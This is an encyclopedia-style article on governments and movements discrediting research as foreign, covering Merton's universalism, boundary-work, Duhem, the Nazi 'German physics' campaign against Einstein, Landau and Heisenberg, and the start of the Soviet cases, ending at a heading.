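# Political delegitimisation of science as foreign to the nation

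## What it means to call a research programme foreign

To delegitimise science as foreign is to deny a body of research its standing by claiming that it belongs to another people, class or country. Governments and political movements have used this charge to deprive researchers of posts, money and permission to publish. The best-known cases come from Nazi Germany, where the German physics (*Deutsche Physik*) movement fought relativity as Jewish, and from the Soviet Union, where a party ruling suppressed genetics in 1948. Since 2024, critics in the United States have called AI safety research (technical and policy work on preventing serious harm from AI systems) un-American.

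A research programme is a body of work by researchers who share problems, methods and standards of evidence. To delegitimise it is to deny that it counts as science, or as acceptable work, on grounds other than its evidence. These grounds can be religious or commercial as well as national. Delegitimisation on national grounds has three elements: an authority or movement with power, a label that places a style of research outside the nation or its culture, and an exclusion that the label serves to justify.

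Calling a research programme "foreign" in this sense refers mainly to the kind of science it involves and the people associated with it, rather than its researchers' nationality. Merton (1938), in *Science and the Social Order*, cites an article in which Johannes Stark, a German Nobel laureate in physics, attacked Heisenberg, Schrödinger, von Laue and Planck for failing to break with the "Jewish physics" of Einstein. None of the four was Jewish, but Stark objected to the kind of physics they did and the people it associated them with.

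"Justify" is also deliberately weaker than "cause". The people who impose an exclusion may really want a rival's chair or a smaller budget, and the label may just be the reason they can give in public. Such a case still counts, because other researchers learn from the public reason which work has become dangerous.

### What the definition leaves out

Research programmes often lose their standing for good reasons. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character. He held that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite (Gieryn, 1983, *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*). Combe answered that Hamilton's measurements did not matter because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not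 an exact one. This dispute was about evidence, and phrenology's country of origin was irrelevant to settling it.

Dismissing scientists for their descent is a different wrong from calling a research programme foreign. The German civil service law of 1933 removed people with a single Jewish grandparent, with some exemptions, whatever they studied. Ball (2014), in *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"*, separates this loss of researchers from the further threat that the state would prescribe what kind of physics anyone could do. Although the two wrongs tend to occur together, a regime can expel a theorist and keep the theory in its textbooks, or punish someone of approved ancestry for teaching it.

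Secrecy rules rest on almost the opposite judgement from delegitimisation, because the officials who impose them think the research is good enough to be worth stealing. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due for an optics meeting in San Diego. Gieryn reports that the department's grounds were that the work might have military uses and that scientists from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe attended such meetings. Secrecy can still do some of the same damage as delegitimisation. A National Academy of Sciences panel warned that year that controls on communication would deter scientists from choosing militarily sensitive fields.

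Budget choices are harder to separate from delegitimisation. A government that cuts every grant by a tenth, or favours chemistry over archaeology because it wants fertiliser, calls nobody foreign. Merton cites a much less clear-cut case. Walter Frank, the director of a new Reich institute for the history of the "new Germany", professed sympathy for the study of ancient history, even that of foreign peoples. But he argued that money previously granted to the Archaeological Institute should go to his own institute, which would have the honour of writing the history of the National Socialist revolution. Moving the money would, by itself, be an ordinary reallocation. Frank's reason for it brings it closer to delegitimisation, although he did not quite call archaeology un-German in the passage Merton cites.

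### Merton's argument

Robert Merton was a young American sociologist at Harvard when he began studying the conditions under which science loses its autonomy. Storer, in his *Introduction* to Merton's collected papers, suggests that the destruction of "non-Aryan science" in Germany helped turn Merton's attention to the subject. Merton read *Science and the Social Order* to the American Sociological Society in December 1937 and published it the next year.

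Merton began from Max Weber's remark that belief in the value of scientific truth is a product of particular cultures and not a fact of nature. If so, Merton reasoned, the belief can also turn into doubt, and science will persist only in societies that supply certain shared assumptions and institutional restraints. Scientists share an "ethos", a set of rules and values that they feel bound by, and they react with scorn and resentment when someone breaks them. Merton saw this reaction in German scientists' resistance to the new order. Trouble begins when another institution demands that its own standards replace those of the ethos. *Purity and objectivity*, in First Things, reproduces the historian Robert Proctor's summary of what Merton expected to follow, which was that once religious doctrine, political demands or economic utility displace intellectual criteria, other institutions control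 science directly. On this account the ideal of "pure science", which can look like vanity, helps protect science from that control.

Four years later, in *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) described the ethos as four norms. The most relevant here is universalism, which requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, its agreement with observation and with established knowledge, and to ignore the race, nationality, religion or class of whoever makes it. His example was the industrial synthesis of ammonia, the work of a German chemist of Jewish descent. "The Haber process cannot be invalidated by a Nuremberg decree," he wrote. Merton also applied universalism to careers, arguing that keeping people out of science for any reason except lack of competence holds back knowledge.

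Merton's account of how people evade the norm is probably the most useful part of the essay. A regime that wants to exclude a group can claim that its members are incapable of science, but their achievements contradict this. Stark could write only that the great physicists had been "almost exclusively" Aryan. So the doctrine also distinguished good science from bad, with Aryans supposedly doing realistic and pragmatic work and non-Aryans dogmatic and formal work. A regime can also deny that the exclusion has anything to do with science. Bernhard Rust, the Reich science minister, insisted in 1936 that his government had removed Marxists as partisans of a political doctrine and not as representatives of science. Merton read both moves as lip service by people who felt they had to appear to respect the norm even while breaking it.

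An obvious objection to Merton's norm of universalism is that scientists constantly break it. In October 1914 ninety-three German scholars and artists, including Planck and Haber, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war, and scientists on both sides later accused the enemy of bias and incompetence. Merton replied that "nationalistic bias" is an insult only among people who already accept universalism; elsewhere the same conduct is called patriotism. His reply shows that scientists recognise the norm but not that they obey it, and some later sociologists, including Michael Mulkay, have treated Merton's norms as a vocabulary that scientists use to make their profession look good in public. Aviles and Vertesi (2026) avoid this dispute by reading the norms as prescriptions, which Merton wrote because he wanted to know what institutions could protect inquiry from populism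 and an authoritarian state. On this reading, universalism can serve as a standard for judging an exclusion, however often scientists fall short of it.

Merton was more tentative about politics. He called it a "provisional assumption" that science develops most fully in a democratic order, and he listed the Medici, Louis XIV and Peter the Great among the patrons of science.

### Boundary-work

Universalism presupposes that people can tell scientific claims from other kinds, but philosophers have never agreed on how. Gieryn set that question aside and studied how scientists draw the line in practice, which he called boundary-work. Scientists attribute selected characteristics to science in order to mark some other activity as non-science, and the characteristics they select depend on that activity. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of research, described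 science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and pure when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn did not think Tyndall was dishonest, since science is all of these things, but Tyndall chose whichever description advanced the claim he was making.

Gieryn found that scientists do this when they want to expand into someone else's territory, push a rival out of their own, or keep outsiders from controlling them. The Edinburgh anatomists were pushing out a rival. Besides disputing the phrenologists' evidence, they charged that religious and political ambitions had corrupted the phrenologists' judgement. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic. The British Association for the Advancement of Science also refused to let him form a phrenological section.

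Scientists also exclude rivals, partly by impugning their motives, so anyone who condemns political labelling has to explain what is wrong with a ministry doing the same. Part of the answer is that some grounds for exclusion are better than others. Gieryn described how people draw boundaries and did not claim that all their grounds are equally good. Combe could in principle have met Hamilton's objection with better measurements, but no measurement can answer the accusation of doing foreign science. The state also has more power than the anatomists did. They controlled lecture halls and learned societies, but phrenologists could still publish and speak to the public, which a state can prevent.

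Gieryn's work also helps explain why scientists, and not only politicians, call research foreign. Stark and Pierre Duhem, whose wartime lectures are discussed below, were both physicists. Scientists who are losing an argument within their field have a motive to redraw its boundary, and calling their opponents' work foreign is one way to do so.

### When origin is evidence

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. "Einstein was a Jew, so relativity is false" is a clear example. Most real versions are less crude. Merton noticed that Nazi theorists had borrowed the idea that social position shapes all thought from the sociology of knowledge, and had used it to discredit "liberal" and "non-Aryan" science. Applied consistently, the idea would also discredit their own science, which they avoided by declaring the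 Führer and his people infallible.

Judging a claim by its origin is a fallacy when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true, but sometimes it does. A reader who cannot check a drug trial has reason to ask whether the manufacturer paid for it, and a laboratory's record of fabricated data is a reason to doubt its next result. Let H be the claim, E the available evidence and O the claim's origin. Origin is irrelevant when P(H | E, O) = P(H | E), meaning that learning the source would not change the estimate of someone who already has the evidence. The two probabilities can differ widely when the only evidence is a press release. Once independent groups have repeated the experiment, they are nearly equal, and who ran it first matters little.

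Even where the origin of research matters, nationality is a poor guide. It is more useful to know who paid, whether the funder could suppress results and whether outsiders can see the data.

Origin can also shape what people study, but that is separate from whether their conclusions are correct. In a note he added to the 1942 essay, Merton discussed a 1948 editorial in a Soviet philosophy journal that rejected the "cosmopolitan" idea of a universal science and maintained that science is national in form and class in content. Merton granted that a country's culture may draw its scientists to some problems and away from others, but he denied that this makes the criteria of validity a matter of national taste. A government may therefore reasonably object that its researchers have taken their whole agenda from abroad and neglected problems at home, and it may fund other problems in response.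 That objection does not show whether the existing results are correct.

### From label to silence

Campaigns of this kind have a recognisable sequence.

1. Someone defines the label. "Formal" or "dogmatic" works better than bare abuse, because it sounds like a description of method.
2. Someone attaches the label to people. Theories hold no posts, so the charge has to reach teachers, students and collaborators. In 1937 Stark used the SS newspaper to protest against the appointment of three professors who had been "disciples" of non-Aryans.
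3. The decision moves to a forum where loyalty counts, such as a ministry, a party newspaper or a tribunal. The people who decide there may be unable to judge the work, and nobody requires them to.
4. A sanction follows: a dismissal, a blocked appointment, a lost grant or a ban on publication.
5. Others censor themselves. They drop a topic, a citation or a foreign colleague before anyone asks them to. This is the hardest step to document, since a paper that nobody wrote leaves little trace.

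The order is idealised. Sanctions sometimes come before anyone has worked out a doctrine to support them, and a campaign can stall at any point.

### Pierre Duhem on "German science"

A French campaign against German science during the First World War stalled early. After the German manifesto of 1914, French scholars responded with articles and books on the failings of German science, including a series of 23 pieces in the newspaper *Le Figaro*. Kleinert (1978), in *Von der Science allemande zur Deutschen Physik*, observes that many of them attacked only the way Germans organised and advertised their research. Duhem, a theoretical physicist and historian of science at Bordeaux, went further and tried to find the national character in the science itself.

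*La science allemande* (Duhem, 1915) contains four lectures that Duhem gave to an association of Catholic students in February and March 1915. He told the students that a priest had recruited him with the warning that foreign thought had enslaved French thought, and he presented the lectures as his modest share in the national defence. He argued that a mathematical science needs axioms, which the mind grasps by intuition or "good sense", and theorems, which it reaches by slow deduction, and that few people excel at both. Germans, in his view, excel at deduction because they are patient and disciplined, but are often short of good sense. He thought this explained why they love algebra and try to turn geometry, mechanics and physics into branches of it.

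Duhem's evidence is thin. He points to the Berlin school of Karl Weierstrass, which rebuilt earlier mathematics with great rigour, and to Weierstrass's pupil Hermann Schwarz, who liked to boast that he was the only mathematician never to have made a mistake. Schwarz's lectures, he adds, had tried the nerves of a French friend. Yet by Duhem's own account, the Frenchman Augustin Cauchy first saw the need for the new rigour, the Norwegian Niels Abel supplied one of its essential tools, and the German Felix Klein defended invention against the excesses of the logicians. Duhem also conceded, as Kleinert notes, that both types of mind occur in both countries and that the greatest scientists show no national character. Given these concessions, it is hard to think of a German discovery that could have counted against his claim.

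Duhem completed little more than the first step of the sequence above. He defined a label carefully, but the Germans he named as fitting it were beyond the reach of any French sanction, and he did not list French colleagues who thought like them. He spoke in a patriotic lecture hall and published a parallel essay in a general review. Loyalty counted in both places, but nobody in either was deciding on a post or a grant. He wanted the two sciences to work together, with the French as architect and the German as mason, and did not ask for an exclusion, though he ended the essay with an insulting Latin tag that made German science the handmaid of French science.

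Colleagues also contradicted him in print during the war. The physiologist Gley, who had no sympathy for Germany, called talk of a German or a French science nonsense. Grasset, a professor of medicine at Montpellier, wrote that science is the accumulated work of Germans, French, English, Russians and Americans, and that his German colleagues' real fault was using their scientific authority to support their opinions as citizens. Some twenty years later, Philipp Lenard, one of the physicists who had signed the manifesto, was promoting a national physics with Stark under a government that could act on it.

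## How physics and mathematics were defined as Jewish in Nazi Germany

Lenard first objected to relativity on scientific grounds. He was an experimenter at Heidelberg who had won the 1905 Nobel Prize for his work on cathode rays, and he criticised the theory as early as 1910. He objected that Einstein had dropped the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, and he distrusted the way general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, treats acceleration. Lenard published his objections in a booklet in 1918, and Einstein answered the same year. *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* (2016) recounts how this criticism took on a nationalist and later an antisemitic tone. Much of what Lenard and his allies came to call Jewish was what they already disliked about theoretical physics.

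### The Berlin campaign of 1920

In 1919 a British expedition reported that starlight bends near the sun as Einstein had predicted, and newspapers made him famous around the world. He was a democrat, a pacifist and a Jew, and German nationalists resented his fame. On 6 August 1920 Paul Weyland, a right-wing publicist with no real scientific training, attacked him in a Berlin daily. Weyland accused him of stealing other people's work, making physics so mathematical that other physicists could not follow it, and promoting the result through propaganda.

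Most of this was old. *Reactionaries and Einstein's Fame* (Van Dongen, 2011) traces the charges of plagiarism and propaganda to Ernst Gehrcke, a respected Berlin spectroscopist, and traces the objections based on physics to Lenard's booklet. Weyland added a hint about who was responsible, writing that Einstein had "a particular press, a particular community". His word for community, *Gemeinde*, also means a religious congregation. He could expect readers to know that the Berlin papers that had praised Einstein most warmly had Jewish publishers.

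Weyland then announced twenty lectures by a Working Society of German Scientists for the Preservation of Pure Science, of which he was probably the only member. On 24 August he and Gehrcke spoke at the Berlin Philharmonic, with Einstein in the audience. Weyland called relativity "scientific Dadaism", after the anti-art movement then scandalising Berlin, and blamed both on the moral decay of postwar Germany. Gehrcke called relativity mass hypnosis, but he also argued that it was inconsistent and unsupported by observation. According to press reports, people at the event handed out antisemitic pamphlets and sold swastika pins. Weyland denied that he was an antisemite, but the following year he said his society aimed to free German science from Jews.

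The campaign soon collapsed. Three of Einstein's Berlin colleagues defended him in the newspapers, and the education minister sent him a letter of support, which the press published. Only one more evening of lectures took place, and Lenard stayed away, although Weyland had put him on the programme. Lenard had taken to Weyland, however. He wrote to the physicist Wilhelm Wien that the young man wanted to combat Einstein "systematically--as un-German".

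In September Lenard and Einstein debated in public for about fifteen minutes at a scientific meeting in Bad Nauheim. They disagreed mainly over the principle of equivalence, on which general relativity rests. When a train brakes, its passengers lurch forward. The principle allows them to treat the train as if a gravitational field were acting on it, and Lenard asked what masses could have produced such a field. Einstein replied that the field was a valid solution of his equations for a suitable arrangement of distant masses. Lenard thought this a purely formal answer to a real difficulty. He also argued that relativity violated physicists' intuition, above all by dismissing the ether. Einstein pointed out that physicists' intuitions had changed over time.

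Lenard's question about the train was reasonable, and nobody's descent has any bearing on this exchange. Lenard left Bad Nauheim in a rage, resigned from the German Physical Society and put up a sign barring its members from his office. He also began to claim that Einstein had a close connection to Moscow. His complaint that relativity was formal and offended intuition was recast in the 1930s as a claim about how Jews think.

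The label became more dangerous as political violence grew. In June 1922 nationalist officers murdered Walther Rathenau, the Jewish foreign minister, and Einstein cancelled a lecture in Leipzig because he feared for his life. Max von Laue, a Berlin physicist and Nobel laureate, spoke on relativity in his place, while Stark supplied the audience with pamphlets against the "Jewish theory". These attacks never persuaded most of the physicists who worked on general relativity. *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* suggests that they may still have discouraged young scientists from entering the field, but it does not count how many.

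### The doctrine of Lenard and Stark

Stark's career was much like Lenard's. He won the 1919 Nobel Prize for showing that an electric field splits the lines in an atom's spectrum, but he struggled with the mathematics of the new physics and believed that Einstein had taken ideas from him. He resigned his chair at Würzburg in 1922 after a dispute with colleagues, failed in a porcelain business, and could not get another professorship. He blamed a "Jewish and pro-Semitic circle" around Planck and Arnold Sommerfeld, the professor of theoretical physics at Munich, neither of whom was Jewish. In May 1924 he and Lenard published an article praising Hitler. Ball attributes the doctrine that followed largely to such grievances. They may well explain why the two men wanted the doctrine, but its content needs separate examination.

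Stark and Lenard denied that science is universal. In *National Socialism and Science* (1934), Stark argued that scientific work "is conditioned by the spiritual and characterological endowments of its practitioners", and that these endowments vary by race. Lenard made the same claim in the title and foreword of *Deutsche Physik*, a four-volume textbook published in 1936 and 1937. He expected the objection that science is international, and answered that science, like everything else people make, depends on race and blood. The volumes mostly taught classical mechanics, heat, optics and electricity.

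The two men derived two types of scientist from this premise. The Nordic scientist, they claimed, observes things as they are, keeps his own wishes out of his observations and accepts the labour of experiment. They claimed that the Jewish scientist begins with his own ideas and builds mathematics with no basis in experience. In their account, he also mixes facts with assertions as an advocate would, suppresses whatever does not suit him, turns theory into dogma and seeks attention from the press. Weyland had said much of this in 1920, but without the racial explanation.

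Bruno Thüring, an astronomer in the movement, took the argument further by claiming, wrongly, that relativity does away with the concept of energy and by calling the theory a declaration of war on the German view of the world. He concluded that it was "less a scientific than a political problem". Anyone who accepted this had a reason to let party officials rather than physicists settle the matter.

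Lenard praised observation and expected others to rely on it, but he kept his own faith in the ether, which no experiment had detected. He wrote that the ether "seems already to indicate the limits of the comprehensible". He also admired the Romantic nature philosophy of Goethe and Schelling, according to which a spirit animates all of nature. Stark had two ways to reclassify any discovery that seemed to contradict him. He allowed that Jews sometimes produced notable results, but said they did so only by imitating the Nordic style. He also looked at the portraits in Lenard's book on great scientists and found Nordic features in nearly all of them, even in Italians like Galileo.

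### Removal by descent

By the time Lenard's textbook appeared, the state had expelled most Jewish academics without needing a theory of Jewish physics. The civil service law of April 1933 covered university professors because they were state employees, and it let officials remove people for their politics as well as their descent. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* attributes about 90 percent of the academic dismissals to "racial" reasons and 9.3 percent to political ones.

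The law and the doctrine could classify the same person differently. Gustav Hertz, who had shared a Nobel Prize with James Franck, had one Jewish grandfather and was therefore "non-Aryan" under the 1933 rules. His war service exempted him from dismissal, though he soon left for a job in industry. Stark still viewed him favourably because he was an experimental physicist. Heisenberg had no Jewish grandparent and was not at risk under the law, yet he became the doctrine's main target.

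Officials also enforced the exclusion of people of Jewish descent unevenly across institutions. They purged the universities at once, but the German Physical Society kept its remaining Jewish members until the education ministry forced it to act in 1938. *The German Physical Society Under National Socialism* (Hoffmann and Walker, 2004) attributes the delay to the society's small importance to the regime's science policy.

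Few of those who stayed in their posts challenged the principle of the law. After the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 ended the exemption for Jewish veterans, Heisenberg protested at a faculty meeting in Leipzig, which took some courage. He argued that men who had fought at the front also belonged to the national community. Ball observes that Heisenberg was disputing who should belong to that community, not whether the state should exclude the rest.

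### Landau's lecture and Bieberbach's types

The law exempted some Jewish professors, but the charge of foreign style helped to remove one of them, the Göttingen number theorist Edmund Landau. He had held his chair since 1909, and the law spared officials who had been in post before the First World War. On 2 November 1933 he arrived to give a first-year calculus lecture and found the room almost empty. Students in the uniform of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, were keeping the others out. Oswald Teichmüller, a gifted twenty-year-old mathematician, led them.

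Teichmüller put his reasons in a letter at Landau's request. He did not dispute Landau's competence, but argued that a calculus course shapes how students think as well as teaching them theorems, that ways of thinking depend on race, and that German beginners should therefore not learn calculus from a Jew. Landau applied to retire and did not teach at Göttingen again.

A few months later, Ludwig Bieberbach supplied a theory for the boycott. He was a professor in Berlin and a distinguished mathematician who had proposed the Bieberbach conjecture about complex functions in 1916. In a lecture in the spring of 1934, he borrowed two types from the psychologist Erich Jaensch. In Jaensch's scheme, people of the J-type, or integrated type, are open to reality and let it form their ideas, while people of the S-type project their own constructions on to reality and accept only what fits. Bieberbach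 assigned German mathematicians such as Gauss and Felix Klein to the first type, and mainly French and Jewish mathematicians to the second. He argued that the Göttingen students had rejected Landau because they found the un-German style of his teaching and research unbearable.

Landau's treatment of π illustrates what Bieberbach disliked. Most people meet π as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. Landau began with the infinite series

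cos x = 1 − x²/2! + x⁴/4! − …

Landau proved that the cosine function has a smallest positive zero and defined π as twice that number, without referring to a circle. The approach is austere, and a teacher might reasonably think it wrong for beginners, but it gives the same π and the same theorems. Physicists who opposed relativity could claim that it was false, but Bieberbach could not say that of Landau's results, so he could object only on grounds of taste and teaching.

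Bieberbach's typology also contradicted Duhem's, in which the Germans were patient deducers who lacked intuition. Bieberbach attributed intuition to the Germans and formalism to the French and the Jews. The two men described the styles in fairly similar ways, but each attributed the better one to his own country. David Hilbert was an especially awkward case because he was both the most famous German mathematician alive and the leading advocate of formal axioms, but Bieberbach still counted him among the Germans.

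The Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy reported Bieberbach's lecture to readers of *Nature* that August. He wrote that people had said foolish things during the war without quite meaning them, and that others might now speak out of fear for their posts, but he drew what he called the more uncharitable conclusion that Bieberbach believed what he said. Bieberbach tried and failed that year to take control of the German mathematicians' association. In 1936 he and Theodor Vahlen founded a journal, *Deutsche Mathematik*, with support from the state's research foundation. It printed ideology but also a good deal of ordinary mathematics, including many of Teichmüller's papers.

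### Stark's offices

For a time, Stark had more power than Bieberbach. When Hitler became chancellor, Stark wrote to Lenard that their moment had come, and he set out to become what Hoffmann and Walker call the "dictator of physics". The new government rewarded his early support with two important posts, but he failed to get several others he sought.

| Position | What Stark achieved | How it ended |
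|---|---|---|
| Reich Physical-Technical Institute, the national standards laboratory | President from 1933; removed all Jews from the advisory committee | The regime forced him into retirement by 1939 |
| German Research Foundation, the main source of grants | President from 1934; withdrew money from theoretical physics | He had to resign in November 1936, and the funding resumed |
| German Physical Society and the physics journals | Announced in September 1933 that his institute would direct German physics | The society chose an industrial physicist, Karl Mey, as president |
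| Prussian Academy of Sciences | Expected election as a Nobel laureate | Laue blocked it |
| Kaiser Wilhelm Society, which ran leading research institutes | Expected the presidency in 1936 | The education minister distrusted him, and it went to the chemist Carl Bosch |

Running the Research Foundation gave Stark his best chance to act on the doctrine, because he could stop grants for a whole style of physics without dismissing anybody. He lost the post after about two years, partly because he had spent the foundation's money on a scheme to extract gold from the moors of southern Germany, and partly because he had allied himself with the education minister's rivals in the party.

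Laue's resistance also helped to stop Stark. At the physicists' meeting in Würzburg in September 1933, he spoke before Stark and told the story of the Church's condemnation of Galileo, and his audience understood whom he meant. Nobody punished Laue for this or for obstructing Stark at the academy. Ball thinks infighting among the National Socialists did more than Laue to stop Stark. The table supports this view, since Stark kept or lost his offices mainly according to who his patrons were.

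### The "white Jew"

People of Jewish descent had not created most of the physics that Stark and Lenard wanted to suppress, which was a more basic difficulty for them. Planck had introduced the quantum in 1900, and Sommerfeld had refined the quantum theory of the atom. Heisenberg and Schrödinger had founded quantum mechanics in 1925 and 1926. Pascual Jordan, who had helped develop Heisenberg's version, was an enthusiastic National Socialist. Max Born, who had worked with Heisenberg and Jordan at Göttingen, was "non-Aryan", but the theory was not his work alone.

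Heisenberg's theory also fitted the supposed Jewish traits badly. Physicists before him had described electrons as circling the nucleus in fixed orbits, which nobody could observe. He set out to use only relations between quantities that are observable in principle. A line in an atom's spectrum comes from a transition between two energy levels, so he gave each physical quantity two labels, m and n, one for each level. To multiply two such quantities x and y he used the rule

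(xy)ₘₙ = Σₛ xₘₛ yₛₙ

where the sum runs over all the intermediate levels s. Under this rule xy and yx are generally different, which troubled him until Born recognised it as the multiplication of matrices, a subject that mathematicians already knew. Todorov, in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, regards the multiplication rule as the essential step and the talk of observables as less important. Even so, Heisenberg had justified an abstract theory by an appeal to what can be observed, and Stark claimed respect for observation as a Nordic virtue. Stark never fully accepted quantum theory, although physicists needed it to understand the effect for which he had won his own Nobel Prize.

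Stark and his allies separated the Jewish spirit from Jewish descent. They claimed that someone of German ancestry could carry this spirit, and they called such a person a "white Jew", a term already in use as slang. The SS weekly *Das Schwarze Korps* wrote in 1937 that "white Jews" should be fought twice as hard as Jews by race, because a Jew by race could not hide where his spirit came from.

Once the label "Jewish" covered non-Jewish Germans because of whom they had studied with, the movement could use it against any theorist and any experimenter who defended one. But this undermined the original theory that ancestry determined how scientists thought, since it implied that their style came from teaching instead. Opponents of the movement suggested that "Jewish science" meant whatever Lenard and Stark could not understand. The movement's treatment of Gustav Hertz and Heisenberg is at least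 consistent with that, since Stark's opinion of each man did not follow from the man's ancestry.

### The attack on Heisenberg

Heisenberg had crossed Stark several times before 1936. In November 1933 he stayed away from a rally of Nazi teachers in Leipzig. In 1934 he and the other laureates whom Stark approached declined to sign a declaration supporting Hitler. That September he defended relativity and quantum theory at a large scientific meeting and mentioned Einstein by name, for which the party ideologue Alfred Rosenberg reprimanded him.

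The dispute became serious because a chair at Munich was at stake. Sommerfeld reached retirement in 1935 and wanted Heisenberg to succeed him. Sommerfeld had trained more than a generation of Germany's best theorists, so his successor would influence what the next generation learned. In December 1935 Stark called Heisenberg "spirit of Einstein's spirit" in a speech at Heidelberg, which a party periodical printed in January.

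Heisenberg replied in February 1936 in the *Völkischer Beobachter*, the party's daily newspaper, with the help of influential sympathisers. He named no physicists, and described research in relativity and quantum theory as one of the most important tasks for German youth. The same issue carried an answer from Stark, who demanded that the kind of physics Heisenberg defended should no longer decisively influence appointments to professorships.

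At this stage Heisenberg still had the advantage. He took his case to Rudolf Mentzel, a senior official in the education ministry, who advised him to find out if other physicists agreed. Heisenberg then wrote to 75 professors of physics with two experimental physicists, Max Wien and Hans Geiger, who had been chosen carefully because Stark could hardly accuse them of abandoning experiment. The three argued that the attacks had to stop for the sake of Germany's reputation abroad, and nearly all of the professors signed. In March 1937 the authorities offered Heisenberg the Munich chair, and he accepted but put off the move until August.

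The delay gave Stark another chance to attack Heisenberg. On 15 July 1937 *Das Schwarze Korps* published a full-page article, "'White Jews' in Science", to which Stark contributed. The article accused Heisenberg of smuggling his article into the party's newspaper, refusing to sign the declaration for Hitler, and dismissing a German assistant to make room for Jewish physicists. None of these charges concerned an error in his physics. It also called him the "Ossietzky of physics", after the pacifist journalist Carl von Ossietzky, whom the regime had sent to a concentration camp, and said that representatives of Judaism in German intellectual life must be eliminated like the Jews themselves.

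Heisenberg's colleagues protested. Sommerfeld wrote a letter, which the rector of Munich University forwarded to the Bavarian ministry with his own complaint, and the Leipzig physicist Friedrich Hund wrote to the education minister. In the following months the Göttingen academy elected Heisenberg a corresponding member. But university officials could not withdraw the accusation, because it had come from the SS.

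Heisenberg therefore wrote to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. He said he would resign if Himmler approved of the attack, and that otherwise Himmler should restore his honour and protect him. The letter reached Himmler through the two men's mothers, who knew each other. Moment's *The Failure of Aryan Physics* notes that Heisenberg said he belonged to no party but signed the letter "Heil Hitler".

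Himmler ordered an investigation, which lasted more than eight months. The Gestapo and SS bugged Heisenberg's house and put spies in his classes, and interrogators questioned him in the basement of the SS headquarters in Berlin. The investigators, who included physicists on the SS staff, found him an apolitical scientist and a good patriot. They kept the distinction between "Jewish" and "Aryan" physics, conceding that he had trained in the first but judging that his work had moved increasingly towards the second.

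Himmler had the report in the spring of 1938 and did nothing for months. On 12 July Ludwig Prandtl, a leading expert in aerodynamics whose research was valuable to the air force, wrote to him on Heisenberg's behalf. Prandtl argued that once a physical law has been discovered, removing it would destroy the knowledge built on it. He gave the example of Heinrich Hertz, a "non-Aryan" whose experiments had demonstrated the existence of electric waves. Hertz had also been Lenard's mentor. But Prandtl also welcomed the disappearance of Jewish researchers he considered inferior and described Einstein as "insufferable as a person". Hoffmann and Walker suggest that this language was meant to make the case acceptable to National Socialists, and other physicists later copied it.

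On 21 July Himmler wrote to Heisenberg that he disapproved of the article and had forbidden further attacks. He explained his reasons in a letter to Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the Gestapo. He wrote that Heisenberg was decent and that "we cannot afford to lose this man or have him killed", because he could train the next generation. Himmler also hoped Heisenberg would help with the "cosmic ice" theory, a fantasy that ice is the basic material of the universe. Nothing in the letter suggests that Himmler had formed a view on relativity.

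Himmler attached a condition to his protection of Heisenberg. He advised him to distinguish clearly for his listeners, in future, between the results of research and the researcher's personal and political attitude. In practice this meant that Heisenberg could teach relativity if he separated it from Einstein, although the advice taken by itself resembles Merton's universalism. Heisenberg had already told Prandtl in March that he would gladly comply and say that he did not share Einstein's politics. When he finally published his defence of modern physics in the movement's own journal, in 1943, he argued that relativity would have emerged without Einstein.

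### The Munich chair and the movement's other gains

Heisenberg did not get the chair despite Himmler's letter. The education ministry, the SS, the Munich faculty and the Nazi University Teachers League continued to fight over it. The movement gained the backing of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the party. In 1939 the chair went to Wilhelm Müller, a mechanical engineer. *Bruno Touschek* (2011) dates the appointment to December and notes that Müller was not a theoretical physicist and had never published in a physics journal.

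Müller opposed the new physics and taught only the classical kind. Walther Gerlach, an experimental physicist at Munich, complained to the dean that nobody there was teaching theoretical physics any more. The dean replied that if Gerlach meant the "so-called modern dogmatic theoretical physics of the Einstein–Sommerfeld stamp", Munich would indeed no longer teach it. The university had stopped teaching a body of physics, as the doctrine's proponents had wanted, and the dean gave the supposed character of that physics as the reason.

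Few other appointments were nearly as important as this one. Alfons Bühl, a former assistant of Lenard's, had directed physics at the technical university in Karlsruhe since 1934, after the regime forced out his predecessor as politically unreliable. Rudolf Tomaschek, another pupil of Lenard's, took over physics at Munich's technical university in 1939. At Heidelberg, Lenard's colleagues made his successor, Walther Bothe, so miserable that Bothe moved to a research institute in the same city.

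The movement won a handful of posts on any reasonable count, though the exact number depends on who counts as a member. Tomaschek, for instance, is hard to classify because he edited a widely used textbook that left out Einstein's name but accepted the older quantum theory and the Lorentz transformation, the mathematical core of special relativity. Opposition was much broader, as nearly all of the 75 professors who received the 1936 letter against the movement signed it. The movement's greatest success by far was Müller's appointment to the Munich chair, but physicists forced his allies into a debate there in 1940, soon after he took up the post.

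## How contact with foreign science was punished in the Soviet Union

In the Soviet Union, a critic could accuse a scientist of publishing abroad, sending a manuscript abroad or giving foreigners too much credit. This was simpler than arguing, as Stark and his allies had to, that a colleague's physics was foreign. It required no theory of Jewish or bourgeois thought, and a list of publications could be enough to prove the charge. Most good scientists also did such things routinely.

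*'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) describes two conflicting demands on Soviet scientists after 1945. Stalin told them in 1946 to overtake and surpass foreign science, while the party's ideologists told them to criticise and destroy it. Critics could accuse a scientist who borrowed Western results of "kowtowing" to the West, and one who ignored them of holding Soviet science back. Almost everyone was open to one of these accusations, so whether a scientist was accused depended largely on who wanted to accuse them.

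### The case against Luzin

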